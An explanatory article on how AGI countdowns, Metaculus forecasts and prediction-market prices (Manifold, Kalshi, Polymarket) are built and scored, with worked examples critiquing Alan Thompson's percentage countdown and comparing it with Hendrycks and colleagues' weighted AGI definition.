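# AGI countdowns and forecasting markets on AI timelines: how they are built, why they move and how far to trust them

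## What an AGI countdown is and what its number can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, and on some definitions most of the physical ones too, rather than just one job such as playing chess or translating text. An AGI countdown is a public indicator meant to show how close AGI is. Some countdowns are percentages that rise towards 100, some are dates that a crowd of forecasters keeps revising, and some are clocks or market prices. In the autumn of 2026, one countdown stood at 99% and another at November 2030. These figures do not conflict, because their makers measure different things.

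### What counts as AGI

Researchers roughly agree on what AGI is but differ on the details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, takes AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors define it by the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, leaving out motor skills and economic value. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, uses this definition. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026), the commentator Alan D. Thompson also requires a machine that can act on the physical world. He is not entirely consistent about the level of ability required. He defines AGI by the level of the median human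 and, a few lines later, as understanding the world at least as well as any human in practically every field, which is a far higher standard.

AGI is defined so loosely that a well-informed person can hold that it already exists. According to Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026), Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was saying so by September 2026, while traders were still betting on whether the AI company OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027.

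The choice of definition can move a forecast by years or by decades. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, has two open questions on general AI. In late October 2026 its users put the first "weakly general" system at 3 September 2027 and the first general system, which has stricter requirements, at 8 November 2030. Surveys of researchers show a much wider gap. One from 2023 by Katja Grace and co-authors, cited by Sarma and colleagues, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues also point out that even when people agree on the definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data, they often reach very different conclusions.

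### Four kinds of indicator

A progress percentage is someone's estimate of how much of the way to AGI the field has covered. Thompson, for example, keeps a dated log of AI and robotics news, judges which items bring machines closer to his definition of AGI, and sets the percentage himself. It stood at 99% in November 2026, and he was holding back the last point until a robot could do something like assemble flat-pack furniture.

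On Metaculus, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into one, from which it takes the median date. Roughly 1,900 people had contributed to the November 2030 figure. Metaculus is not a prediction market, since nobody on it buys or sells anything.

Clocks and dashboards display forecasts that people make elsewhere. The "Big Clock" on Manifold's AI page is based on a single market, *AGI When?*, and contains no information beyond the bets made there. Traders bet play money on the year in which an AI system will first be able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a public web page, combines forecasts from several sites.

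The last kind of number is the market price of a bet that a company will announce AGI. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 15 cents, traders as a group consider the event roughly 15% likely. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that prices on the two markets implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, apparently 2026.

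These contracts are easy to misread. The contract on Solflare's trading page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI. A company could announce AGI without having it, or have it and not announce it. In April 2026 the price implied a 44% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed 71% for an announcement by any company before the same date. Some of that difference may come from the dates of the two prices, but the second figure should also be higher because an announcement by any of many firms would count.

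### Three readings of one forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster divides 100% of probability over the years to come. The numbers are invented.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030–2031 | 15% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 75% |
| 2037–2056 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2056, or never | 10% | – |

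The right-hand column shows the cumulative probability, and most published figures come from a column like it. The median date is when it reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. The quartiles are when it reaches 25% and 75%, here the end of 2028 and the end of 2036. The interquartile range between them contains half of the forecaster's probability. A fixed-date probability is the chance that AGI arrives before a chosen date, such as the forecaster's 35% for 1 January 2030. The forecaster also gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027.

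A journalist could report this forecast as "AGI by 2031", as "35% before 2030" or as "10% next year". All three would be accurate, but readers would probably attribute them to an enthusiast, a moderate and a sceptic.

The forecaster with a median of 2031 gives that year only a 7% or 8% chance and puts half of the probability on later dates or on never, so the median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2031. The median can also move while the chance of AGI by a given date stays the same. If the forecaster takes five percentage points from 2037–2056 and adds them to 2030–2031, the median moves from the end of 2031 to the middle of that year, but the chance of AGI before 2030 stays at 35%. A clock set to the median would move six months closer to AGI even though the forecast for the next three years had not changed.

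Some sites instead publish a mean year, which is more sensitive than the median to distant dates. Computing the mean for the invented forecast requires choosing a year to stand for "after 2056, or never". The mean falls at the start of 2036 if that year is 2057 and in 2040 if it is 2100, while the median stays at the end of 2031. A Manifold user ran into this difference between mean and median on the market behind the Big Clock. The headline was "2031 expected", but the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Another user explained that the headline was an average of the years, weighted by their probabilities.

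Metaculus prints a median with the quartiles in brackets. In October 2026, the median for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The crowd saw a 25% chance of arrival before late March 2028, and another 25% chance of arrival after October 2036 or not at all. The range extends about two and a half years before the median and almost six years after it, as one would expect for an event that cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. These three dates put the chance of general AI before 1 January 2030 between 25% and 50%. Finding the exact value requires the whole curve, which Metaculus lets users display as a cumulative probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expresses the crowd's February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

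In late October 2026, the lower quartile of Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date already a month in the past. This could be because some forecasters had not updated old predictions, or because some thought a qualifying system already existed and Metaculus had yet to confirm it, since the site can settle a question some time after the event.

### Why the figures do not compare

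A figure of "99% complete" is one person's measure of how much of the way to AGI has been covered. Unlike "50% by 2030" or "11% this year", it includes no timeframe, and the remaining 1% could take a month or a decade. It does not mean that AGI is 99% likely by any date.

"50% by 2030" and "11% this year" are both statements of probability. A median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, while a contract on this year fixes the date and leaves the probability to be estimated. Anyone with the full distribution can convert one form into the other. A low probability for next year and an early median can come from the same forecast, as they do in the table above.

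The two forecasts are about different events, and no arithmetic can remove that difference. The 11% concerns a statement by OpenAI, while the Metaculus median concerns a system that meets a list of written conditions, whoever builds it and whatever its maker calls it. Someone could consistently accept both numbers, or accept one and think the other badly wrong.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters use two measures of how good a set of probabilities was. Calibration is the match between the probabilities and how often the events happen: among all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five occurs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For two forecasts the sum looks like this:

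- 80% on an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% on an event that does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065. A forecaster who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question and score 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. If half of the events occur, that forecaster is perfectly calibrated but still no help to anyone. You can see this from the Brier score but not from calibration alone.

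Squaring the gap also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes that the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse. Metaculus ranks its users by other formulas but also advises them to enter the probability they believe.

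The Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions across all subjects that resolved in 2021. It is not yet known whether that skill carries over to AGI, because the main questions about its arrival are still open. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's chief weaknesses. Thompson's percentage can never have a Brier score, because it doesn't give the probability of any event.

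One missed date is weak evidence against a forecast. In early 2025 the lower quartile on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was 10 October 2026, so the crowd gave a 25% chance of general AI before that day. The day passed and the question stayed open, which should happen three times out of four even with a perfectly calibrated crowd.

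To judge a countdown, a reader can start with how its makers arrive at the number, whether by one person's judgement or by pooling forecasts and prices, and then check exactly what event would settle it. The reader can next look at how the number has moved and whether those movements carry any information, then compare it with surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters and the bond market. The last step is to check how well its makers have done on AI questions that already have an answer.

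## How a progress percentage is made: Alan Thompson's countdown and its alternatives

Thompson publishes the evidence for each percentage point in his countdown, but he has not published a rule for turning that evidence into points.

### From an announcement to a percentage

*Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* starts from a sketch of the median human. She is a 30-year-old woman in India with an IQ of about 100, who speaks two languages and can hold roughly seven items in mind. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she cannot build a house. Thompson turns the sketch into a table of 15 abilities. Seven are cognitive, including not making things up. Six are senses, including taste, smell and knowing where one's limbs are. The other two are making coffee and assembling furniture.

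One reader objected to the physical requirements by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who was no less intelligent after he lost the use of his body. Thompson replied that Hawking had moved normally for two decades before that, and that the main IQ tests for under-18s include handling blocks and other objects. His reply is better as an explanation of how human minds develop than as a reason to require hands of a machine, which might learn about the physical world in some other way. Still, the countdown uses his definition, so he has given most of the recent points to robots.

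Thompson then follows the news and keeps a log, in which each entry has a month, a summary and links to sources. He labels some entries "INFO", meaning that they do not affect the countdown, and gives the others a percentage, which sometimes repeats the previous one but has never fallen. He does not raise the percentage for endorsements. When Jensen Huang and Mark Gubrud, who was using the term AGI in 1997, both declared in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, he logged their statements as INFO.

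| Date | What Thompson credited | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | GPT-3, an OpenAI language model | 20% to 30% |
| May 2022 | Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm | 31% to 39% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 42% to 48% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, a Google model that scored 90% on a broad exam-style test | 56% to 61% |
| September 2024 | o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering | 76% to 81% |
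| December 2024 | o3, its successor | 84% to 88% |
| November 2025 | Nested Learning, a Google design for models that go on learning after training | 95% to 96% |
| January 2026 | A plan to put Google's AI into Boston Dynamics' humanoid robots | 96% to 97% |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2, a Google model that controls a whole humanoid body | 97% to 98% |

The countdown reached 99% in September 2026.

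Only Thompson's judgement connects the middle column to the last one. In January 2026 he added a point because two companies said what they aimed to do. In July 2024 he added one when Google's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later he added none when models from OpenAI and Google reached gold. In his entry on another model that month, he explained that he was waiting for more abilities of the average human. That rule is sensible for a countdown to the median human, but it should also have ruled out the point for the silver medal and the four points for o3. The scores he listed for o3 came from expert-level tests, including mathematics problems that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve.

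The percentage does not come from the table of 15 abilities. If each ability counted equally, a machine that lacked only furniture assembly would score 93%, not 99%.

The log also doesn't match the definition, because the definition describes one machine and the log adds up the feats of dozens of machines from different companies. A robot cracked an egg with one hand in May 2026, for example, and a different system overtook ordinary people on trick questions that September. The field could have shown nearly every ability on Thompson's list without any single system coming close to having them all.

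### Why 99% does not give a date

The table below divides the remaining points by the recent pace to give a rough estimate of the time left, for the end of each year and for November 2026.

| Date | Countdown | Points gained since the previous December | When it would reach 100% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 39% | 8 | 2030 |
| December 2023 | 64% | 25 | Mid-2025 |
| December 2024 | 88% | 24 | Mid-2025 |
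| December 2025 | 96% | 8 | Mid-2026 |
| November 2026 | 99% | 3 | March 2027 |

In 2024 the countdown rose by two points a month. At that pace, the remaining 12 points would take six months. A year later, four points remained and the pace had dropped to eight points a year, so the same calculation again put AGI six months away.

Thompson's readers have tried more elaborate versions. In June 2023, Dennis Xiloj had GPT-4 project the milestones forward and got 18 July 2025. By December, after a run of large gains, the same method gave 26 January 2025. Two other readers, writing under pseudonyms, got July 2026 and October 2026, the latter by fitting a polynomial curve. Thompson printed all four dates, and all four have passed. The countdown stood at 88% on the earliest and 99% on the latest. The polynomial was off by one point, but that shows only that it predicted well how Thompson would go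 on awarding points.

The gap between Thompson's countdown and 100 has shrunk to about a third of its size each year, from 36 points at the end of 2023 to 12 at the end of 2024, 4 at the end of 2025 and 1 in November 2026. A gap that keeps shrinking by the same fraction never closes, so the curve that best fits the last three years implies that AGI never arrives. A straight line through the last eleven months implies that it arrives in March 2027. There is no good reason to believe either projection, because nothing makes each of Thompson's points take the same amount of time.

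The ceiling at 100 probably explains much of this pattern, since someone who has reached 97% and expects more news has to add points sparingly. Thompson added eight points for Gato in 2022, when there was plenty of room. The successive versions of Gemini Robotics are far more capable, but he added only one point for each, in March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026.

AI progress did not slow as the countdown did. On a capabilities index published by Epoch AI, a research group, the best model's score rose by 7.6 points in the six months to December 2025 and by 7.4 in the next six, with a margin of about three points either way on the recent scores. Thompson's countdown rose by two percentage points and then one over the same periods. He did not raise it for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although he recorded near-perfect results on several hard tests, because most of what he was still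 waiting for was outside what such models do. He tracks superhuman feats on a separate checklist, which he now updates more often than the countdown. Epoch AI's index has no upper limit, so its gains don't have to shrink as scores rise, but it also has no score that marks AGI, so it cannot be used to judge how far off AGI is.

### The checkpoints at 50%, 60% and 80%

Thompson wrote down three checkpoints for the middle of the scale. Around 50%, models should be grounded and truthful. Around 60%, a language model should be running an autonomous body that can move and handle things. Around 80%, a machine should pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires it to walk into an unfamiliar house, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee.

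The countdown reached 50% in June 2023, when Harvard researchers found a way to nudge a model's internal activity towards true answers. The technique made models more truthful, but not fully truthful. In February 2025, with the countdown at 90%, Thompson logged a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5 on a test designed to provoke false statements. By the time the countdown was at 95%, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that GPT-5 made things up in response to more than 30% of the questions in another such test, though Anthropic's models did so much less often. Either the checkpoint required only some progress on truthfulness, or the countdown passed it early.

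He stated a stricter rule for the next one. When GPT-4 came out, he noted that the countdown could not reach 60% without a physical body. He then raised it from 56% to 61% because of Gemini Ultra, which has no body. Thompson could fairly answer that other entries had already met the condition, such as one from October 2023 in which Boston Dynamics connected its robot dog to ChatGPT.

The coffee test is harder to date. In January 2024, with the countdown at 64%, Thompson logged a humanoid that had learned to make coffee by watching people. In September 2024 he wrote that NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, had walked into an unfamiliar house and made filter coffee from scratch. He named Wozniak's test but put a question mark after the part about finding the tools. That month the countdown passed 80%, the checkpoint for this test, but he gave the five points to o1, a language model, and filed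 the coffee under INFO. He returned to the test in September 2026, when the countdown was at 98% or 99%. The checkpoint was in the right place if NEO passed in 2024, but if no robot passed until 2026, the countdown had nearly finished without meeting a condition meant for 80%.

Thompson's countdown has no checkpoints above 80%, and its last point depends on furniture assembly. In July 2026 he explained that the IKEA test remained open because Gemini Robotics 2 could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but could screw one in during only 36%, which is worse than a typical person. However, his table of abilities has furniture assembly ticked for 2026. Touch is ticked too, although in September he still listed sensory grounding among the gaps. The 2026 column may show what he expects by the end of the year. If it doesn't, the page contradicts itself on the task that matters most to the percentage.

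Thompson has not specified which piece of furniture, how many attempts the robot gets or who decides whether it succeeded. Some Metaculus questions also depend on one last criterion, but their conditions are written down. Thompson's conditions can shift, as an earlier remark shows. In February 2025, with the countdown at 88%, he wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as humanoids running multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, came to life. Later that month the robotics company Figure showed humanoids running on such a model, and he added two percentage points for them.

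### What the log is good for

Readers can find these inconsistencies because Thompson keeps his record public, which few commentators on AI do. He also does not appear to revise his percentages afterwards. The March 2025 version of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* has the same percentages, entry by entry, as the current version. He has since removed a note about an OpenAI rumour and added one about a smell sensor, but neither changed the percentage. A reader who thinks he was too generous to GPT-4 can follow his links to the evidence he used and award different points. Even without the percentages, the log would be useful as a dated history of what AI and robots could do.

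The percentages are the weak part of the countdown. Because Thompson publishes no weights, one person could read the log and arrive at 70% while another arrived at 99%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The countdown also can't be given a Brier score, so Thompson can leave it at 99% for ten years, or raise it to 100% tomorrow, without harming his record.

### An index with published weights

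*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assigns points by a public scheme instead of private judgement. Its standard for AGI is what a well-educated adult can do. To decide what that includes, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10 points.

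Each ability breaks down into smaller parts. Mathematics consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, each worth two points. Long-term memory storage has four points for learning associations, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, three for retaining the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. A grader sets tasks adapted from tests for people, decides how much of each part the system can do, and adds up the points.

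| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

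Thompson and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) both quote 58% for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The current figure is 57%, which matches the sum of the ten scores. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so a year's worth of newer systems had no official score. Thompson has kept more up to date, adding to his log most months.

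Published weights can still be wrong. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could score 90% on speed and zero on memory storage and still earn nine points towards general intelligence, even though it could retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They call equal weighting one of many reasonable choices, warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

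The choice makes a large difference. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If the total were a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero, since one of the ten is zero. Anyone can do these calculations because the ten scores are public, but nobody can do the same for Thompson's 99%.

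A total of 57% doesn't give a date, so Khoja, who co-wrote the definition paper, made a separate forecast. He and Hiscott sorted the missing points by what it would take to earn them. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and reasoning, but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja then gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those figures.

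Simple division gives almost the same answer. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would reach 95% in September 2028. The agreement is mostly luck, because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points between the two models. These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and by the same method they would never improve.

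### Thompson's objections

Thompson published a reply in October 2025, the month the paper came out. His main complaint is that its authors moved the goalposts. He argues that AGI has always meant the median human, while their 100% describes a highly proficient, well-educated one. He is right that they set a higher standard. They say that a full score means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

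This explains little of the difference between the two numbers, though. Thompson compares their score for GPT-5 with the 88% he gave o3, which he considers a similar model. GPT-5 lost ten points because it could not store new memories, while the median human can easily remember what a friend said yesterday. It lost another four for making up facts. Lowering the standard from a well-educated adult to an average one would restore few of those points. Thompson's complaint about expert standards is also hard to reconcile with the points he gave o3 for expert-level tests.

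The larger disagreement is over how much weight to give memory. In September 2026, with his countdown at 98%, Thompson named three remaining gaps: physical embodiment, sensory grounding and adaptive learning. Together they had to fit into the last two points. Adaptive learning is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage, which is worth ten points by itself in their scheme. Even ten may be too few, given how hard it would be to work with a colleague who forgot everything overnight.

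Thompson also calls the underlying theory of intelligence controversial. He cites critics who want to break it up, and points out that Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors, regards general intelligence as a statistical artefact. But the score is just the sum of ten ability scores, so it is the same whether or not a single general factor lies behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge definitions of AGI, contains a better defence. Psychologists had settled on the ten abilities before anyone used them to grade machines, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured system fails. The paper adds that this protection does not cover the weights or the way the tests were adapted, which are recent choices that the definition's authors need to disclose.

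The two sides treat robots differently because they want to measure different things. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they are interested in the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Thompson thinks an intelligence that can't act on the physical world is not general. Their score is more useful for questions about office work, and his for questions about work in warehouses and kitchens.

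His last objection is that the author list is biased, particularly because it includes a long-time critic of AI from New York University. But that critic is only one of 33 authors, and another, Khoja, gives even odds of a near-perfect score by the end of 2028, which is not a sceptical forecast.

### A clock set by an institute

The business school IMD runs an AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock for nuclear war. Midnight stands for "uncontrolled" AGI, meaning autonomous systems that operate without human oversight and could do serious harm. According to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, a team of experts at one of the school's research centres chose the opening position, 29 minutes to midnight. The team looks at how sophisticated AI systems are, how autonomously they work and how far they can act in the world, according to IMD's *AI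 Safety Clock* page.

After the launch in September 2024, the team moved the clock forward in steps, and an earlier version of IMD's page showed it at 24 minutes. IMD (2025) announced a jump to 20 minutes in September 2025, the largest single move until then, and attributed it to a new phase in how companies were building and using AI. IMD (2026) announced a move to 18 minutes in March, and the clock still showed 18 minutes in September 2026.

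This clock measures danger, so it can diverge from forecasts of AGI. Better oversight could justify moving the hands back even as AI improved, and AGI that people kept under control would not bring the clock to midnight. Like Thompson's points, the minutes are hard to convert into time. The clock moved nine minutes in its first year, and at that rate the remaining 20 would have run out at the end of 2027. After it moved two minutes in its second year, the same calculation has the remaining 18 lasting until 2035.

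## How forecasts and prices are turned into a date

Forecasts on Metaculus and prices on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket can be turned into a date with some arithmetic, unlike Thompson's points or IMD's minutes. The date's reliability depends on how each site collects its probabilities and what its users gain from being accurate.

### How Metaculus pools its forecasts

A Metaculus user answers a date question by building a curve from one to five bell-shaped humps (logistic distributions), setting the centre, width and weight of each. Someone who expects AGI around 2029 or, if current methods fail, in the 2040s can enter two humps. If the question has an open upper end, the user can put probability beyond the last date on the chart, which covers both a very late arrival and no arrival at all.

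Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and gives newer ones more weight. The *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*. For a yes-or-no question, the site takes the weighted median of the probabilities. For a date question, it averages the users' probability curves and takes the median date of the combined curve.

These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If all of the roughly 1,900 people behind the November 2030 figure still had active forecasts, the newest 60 forecasts would carry half the weight and the newest 190 about 90%. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age in days, so the newest forecasts on a quiet question may be months old. Users can also reaffirm a forecast without changing it, which makes it count as the newest and can shift the median date even though nobody has changed their mind.

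Metaculus scores a forecast on a date question by how much probability it put near the date the event happened. According to the site's *Scores FAQ*, the score is based on the natural logarithm of *f*, the height of the forecaster's curve at that date. Heights are scaled so that a flat curve, which treats all dates in the range alike, has a height of 1. The Baseline score compares the forecast with that flat curve and is roughly 50 × ln *f*.

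If a question covers 40 years and AGI arrives in 2030, a flat forecast gives each year 2.5% and scores 0. A forecaster who gave 2030 a 10% chance has a curve four times as high as the flat one in that year and scores +69, while one who gave it 0.5% scores −80. Metaculus limits how sharp a curve can be and adds a small constant to every curve, so scores on such questions run from −230 to +183. If the event falls outside the range, the site scores only the total probability the forecaster placed outside it, so forecasts of "in 2150" and "never" can get the same score.

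Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards people for entering what they believe, but it gives them very little reason to hurry. Metaculus averages each score over the whole scheduled life of a question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If the question above had opened in 2020 and was due to close in 2060, the +69 would shrink to about +17, because AGI would have arrived with three quarters of that period left.

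Without those zeros, users could game the scoring. For example, a question on whether a new astronaut will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A user could therefore forecast nearly 100% at first, get a high score if a landing came soon, and lower the forecast later if it didn't. The zeros prevent this, but they also mean that a correct forecast of early AGI scores few points.

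Forecasters who predict late AGI get no reward for decades. Metaculus awards medals every year, but an open question contributes no score, and it never will if the site annuls it because its wording can no longer be applied. People who keep such forecasts up to date mostly do it out of interest or to be recognized for having been right.

Forecasters can also copy the crowd. Williams, answering a user on Metaculus' behalf, agreed that someone who copied the community prediction at all times would get a high Baseline score. The site hides that prediction when a question opens, so the first forecasters can't copy it, but people forecasting five years later can. A crowd of 1,900 forecasters may therefore hold far fewer independent opinions.

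A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* has a different complaint, that users can't choose how much to bet. An expert who is sure the crowd is wrong gets no more say than a stranger who is guessing, but a rich crank gets no more say either. On a market, the expert and the crank could both bet as much as they liked.

### Manifold's automated market maker

Manifold uses an automated market maker, which is a formula with a pool of shares. It always offers a price, so traders don't need to find someone to take the other side of a bet. Each Yes share pays one unit of mana, the site's play money, if the event happens, and each No share pays one if it doesn't.

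In the simplest version of the formula, the number of Yes shares in the pool multiplied by the number of No shares must stay constant. The probability is the No shares' fraction of the total. Take a pool with 1,000 of each, which gives 50%, and a trader who bets 106 mana on Yes:

1. The market maker turns the mana into 106 Yes shares and 106 No shares and adds them to the pool.
2. It hands the trader Yes shares until the product is back at one million, which takes about 201 shares.
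3. The pool now holds about 905 Yes and 1,106 No shares, so the probability is 55%.

If 55% was the right probability, the trader will on average get back 111 mana for the 106 spent, a profit of about five. That is a small reward for removing a five-point error, especially if the market settles years later. It is also easy to cause an error, because Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, and betting all of it on Yes in this pool would push the probability from 50% to 80%.

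Real pools are about this size. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* had about 1,100 mana in its pool, although 305 people had traded 150,000 mana in all. Other traders make the price in such markets somewhat harder to move by leaving standing offers at prices they like. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, for instance, one trader offered to bet 250 mana on No at 55%.

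On 13 April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2032?* stood at 69%, while the market for 2033 stood at 68%. These prices are inconsistent, because AGI before 2032 is also AGI before 2033, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Both markets belong to a set that one user created, with a separate market for each year up to 2048. Each market has its own pool, and the software doesn't keep their prices consistent with one another.

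A trader could lock in a profit from this gap by buying a Yes share in the 2033 market and a No share in the 2032 market, which would together cost 99 and pay at least 100. Nobody had done so, presumably because the gain was only 1%, the wait could last until January 2032, and the trader's own purchases would close the gap almost at once.

AI agents also trade on Manifold. On the market *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running as a team, said they had been betting on the site since February 2026. They argued that AGI before 2027 was too aggressive a forecast, citing their own inability to learn without writing notes to themselves. Metaculus, by contrast, excludes bots from its community prediction by default.

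The Big Clock's headline year is an average rather than a median. It comes from a single Manifold market with one option per year, and the last option, 2049, stands for "2049 or later". The formula therefore counts AGI in 2090 as AGI in 2049, and the clock can never show a year later than 2049.

The clock's date swings widely even though its pool of about 30,000 mana is far larger than those of the yearly markets. On one day in March 2026, its Manifold page showed 2036 and 2038 at different times. By May the headline date was 2046, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly markets. An average of 2046 on a scale that ends at 2049 allows at most about a 17% chance of arrival before 2029, even if all the remaining probability is in the last bucket, but the yearly market for 2029 had stood at 29% in April.

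Part of the difference may be real. The clock depends on a demanding Turing test that may never take place, and one trader doubted that any company would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. Still, a reader who sees only the clock would conclude that Manifold's traders expect AGI in the mid-2040s. The Information reported that they gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2036. If that year came from the clock, it was an average, and the even-odds date could have been years earlier.

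### Order books on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with each other. Each contract has an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. When one trader bids 45 cents for Yes and another bids 55 cents for No, the exchange holds their combined dollar and later pays it to whichever trader was right. If nobody makes an offer, there is no trade, and the last price can become outdated.

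This means that a contract has two prices at any moment. In early 2026 the research vendor Octagon AI listed these prices for Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement of AGI:

| Announcement | Buy Yes | Buy No | Highest bid for Yes | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16¢ | 85¢ | 15¢ | 15.5¢ |
| Before 2028 | 28¢ | 73¢ | 27¢ | 27.5¢ |
| Before 2030 | 48¢ | 57¢ | 43¢ | 45.5¢ |

Buying No at 57 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 43 cents, which is how the fourth column was derived. Octagon gave the chance of an announcement before 2030 as 48%, which was the price for buying Yes immediately. An immediate seller would have received 43 cents, and the midpoint is a fairer summary than either price. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint, but shows the last trade price when the two prices are more than 10 cents apart.

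The gap was one cent on the two nearer dates and five on the furthest, as one would expect if fewer people want to tie up money until 2030. None of the midpoints reaches 50% either, so these contracts imply a median date after the end of 2029. Any more exact date requires an assumption about later years.

### From yearly prices to a median date

Manifold's yearly markets cover enough dates to build a countdown by hand. The first nine open markets on 13 April 2025 looked like this:

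| AGI before 1 January | Price | Price in order | Year it adds | Hazard rate for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% | Rest of 2025 | 5% |
| 2027 | 13% | 13% | 2026 | 8% |
| 2028 | 32% | 32% | 2027 | 22% |
| 2029 | 56% | 56% | 2028 | 35% |
| 2030 | 61% | 61% | 2029 | 11% |
| 2031 | 66% | 66% | 2030 | 13% |
| 2032 | 69% | 68.5% | 2031 | 7% |
| 2033 | 68% | 68.5% | 2032 | 0% |
| 2034 | 73% | 73% | 2033 | 14% |

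The first step is to correct any later price that is lower than an earlier one, because a cumulative probability cannot fall over time. The usual method is to replace both prices with their average, here 68.5%. The markets for 2038 and 2039 needed the same correction.

The next step is to calculate each year's hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it has not arrived before. During 2028, the cumulative probability rises from 32% to 56%, a gain of 24 percentage points. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the start of the year is 68%, so the hazard rate is 24 ÷ 68, or 35%.

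The curve crosses 50% during 2028. A straight line from 32% at the start of the year to 56% at the end reaches 50% after (50 − 32) ÷ 24, or three quarters of the year, so the median date is about 1 October 2028.

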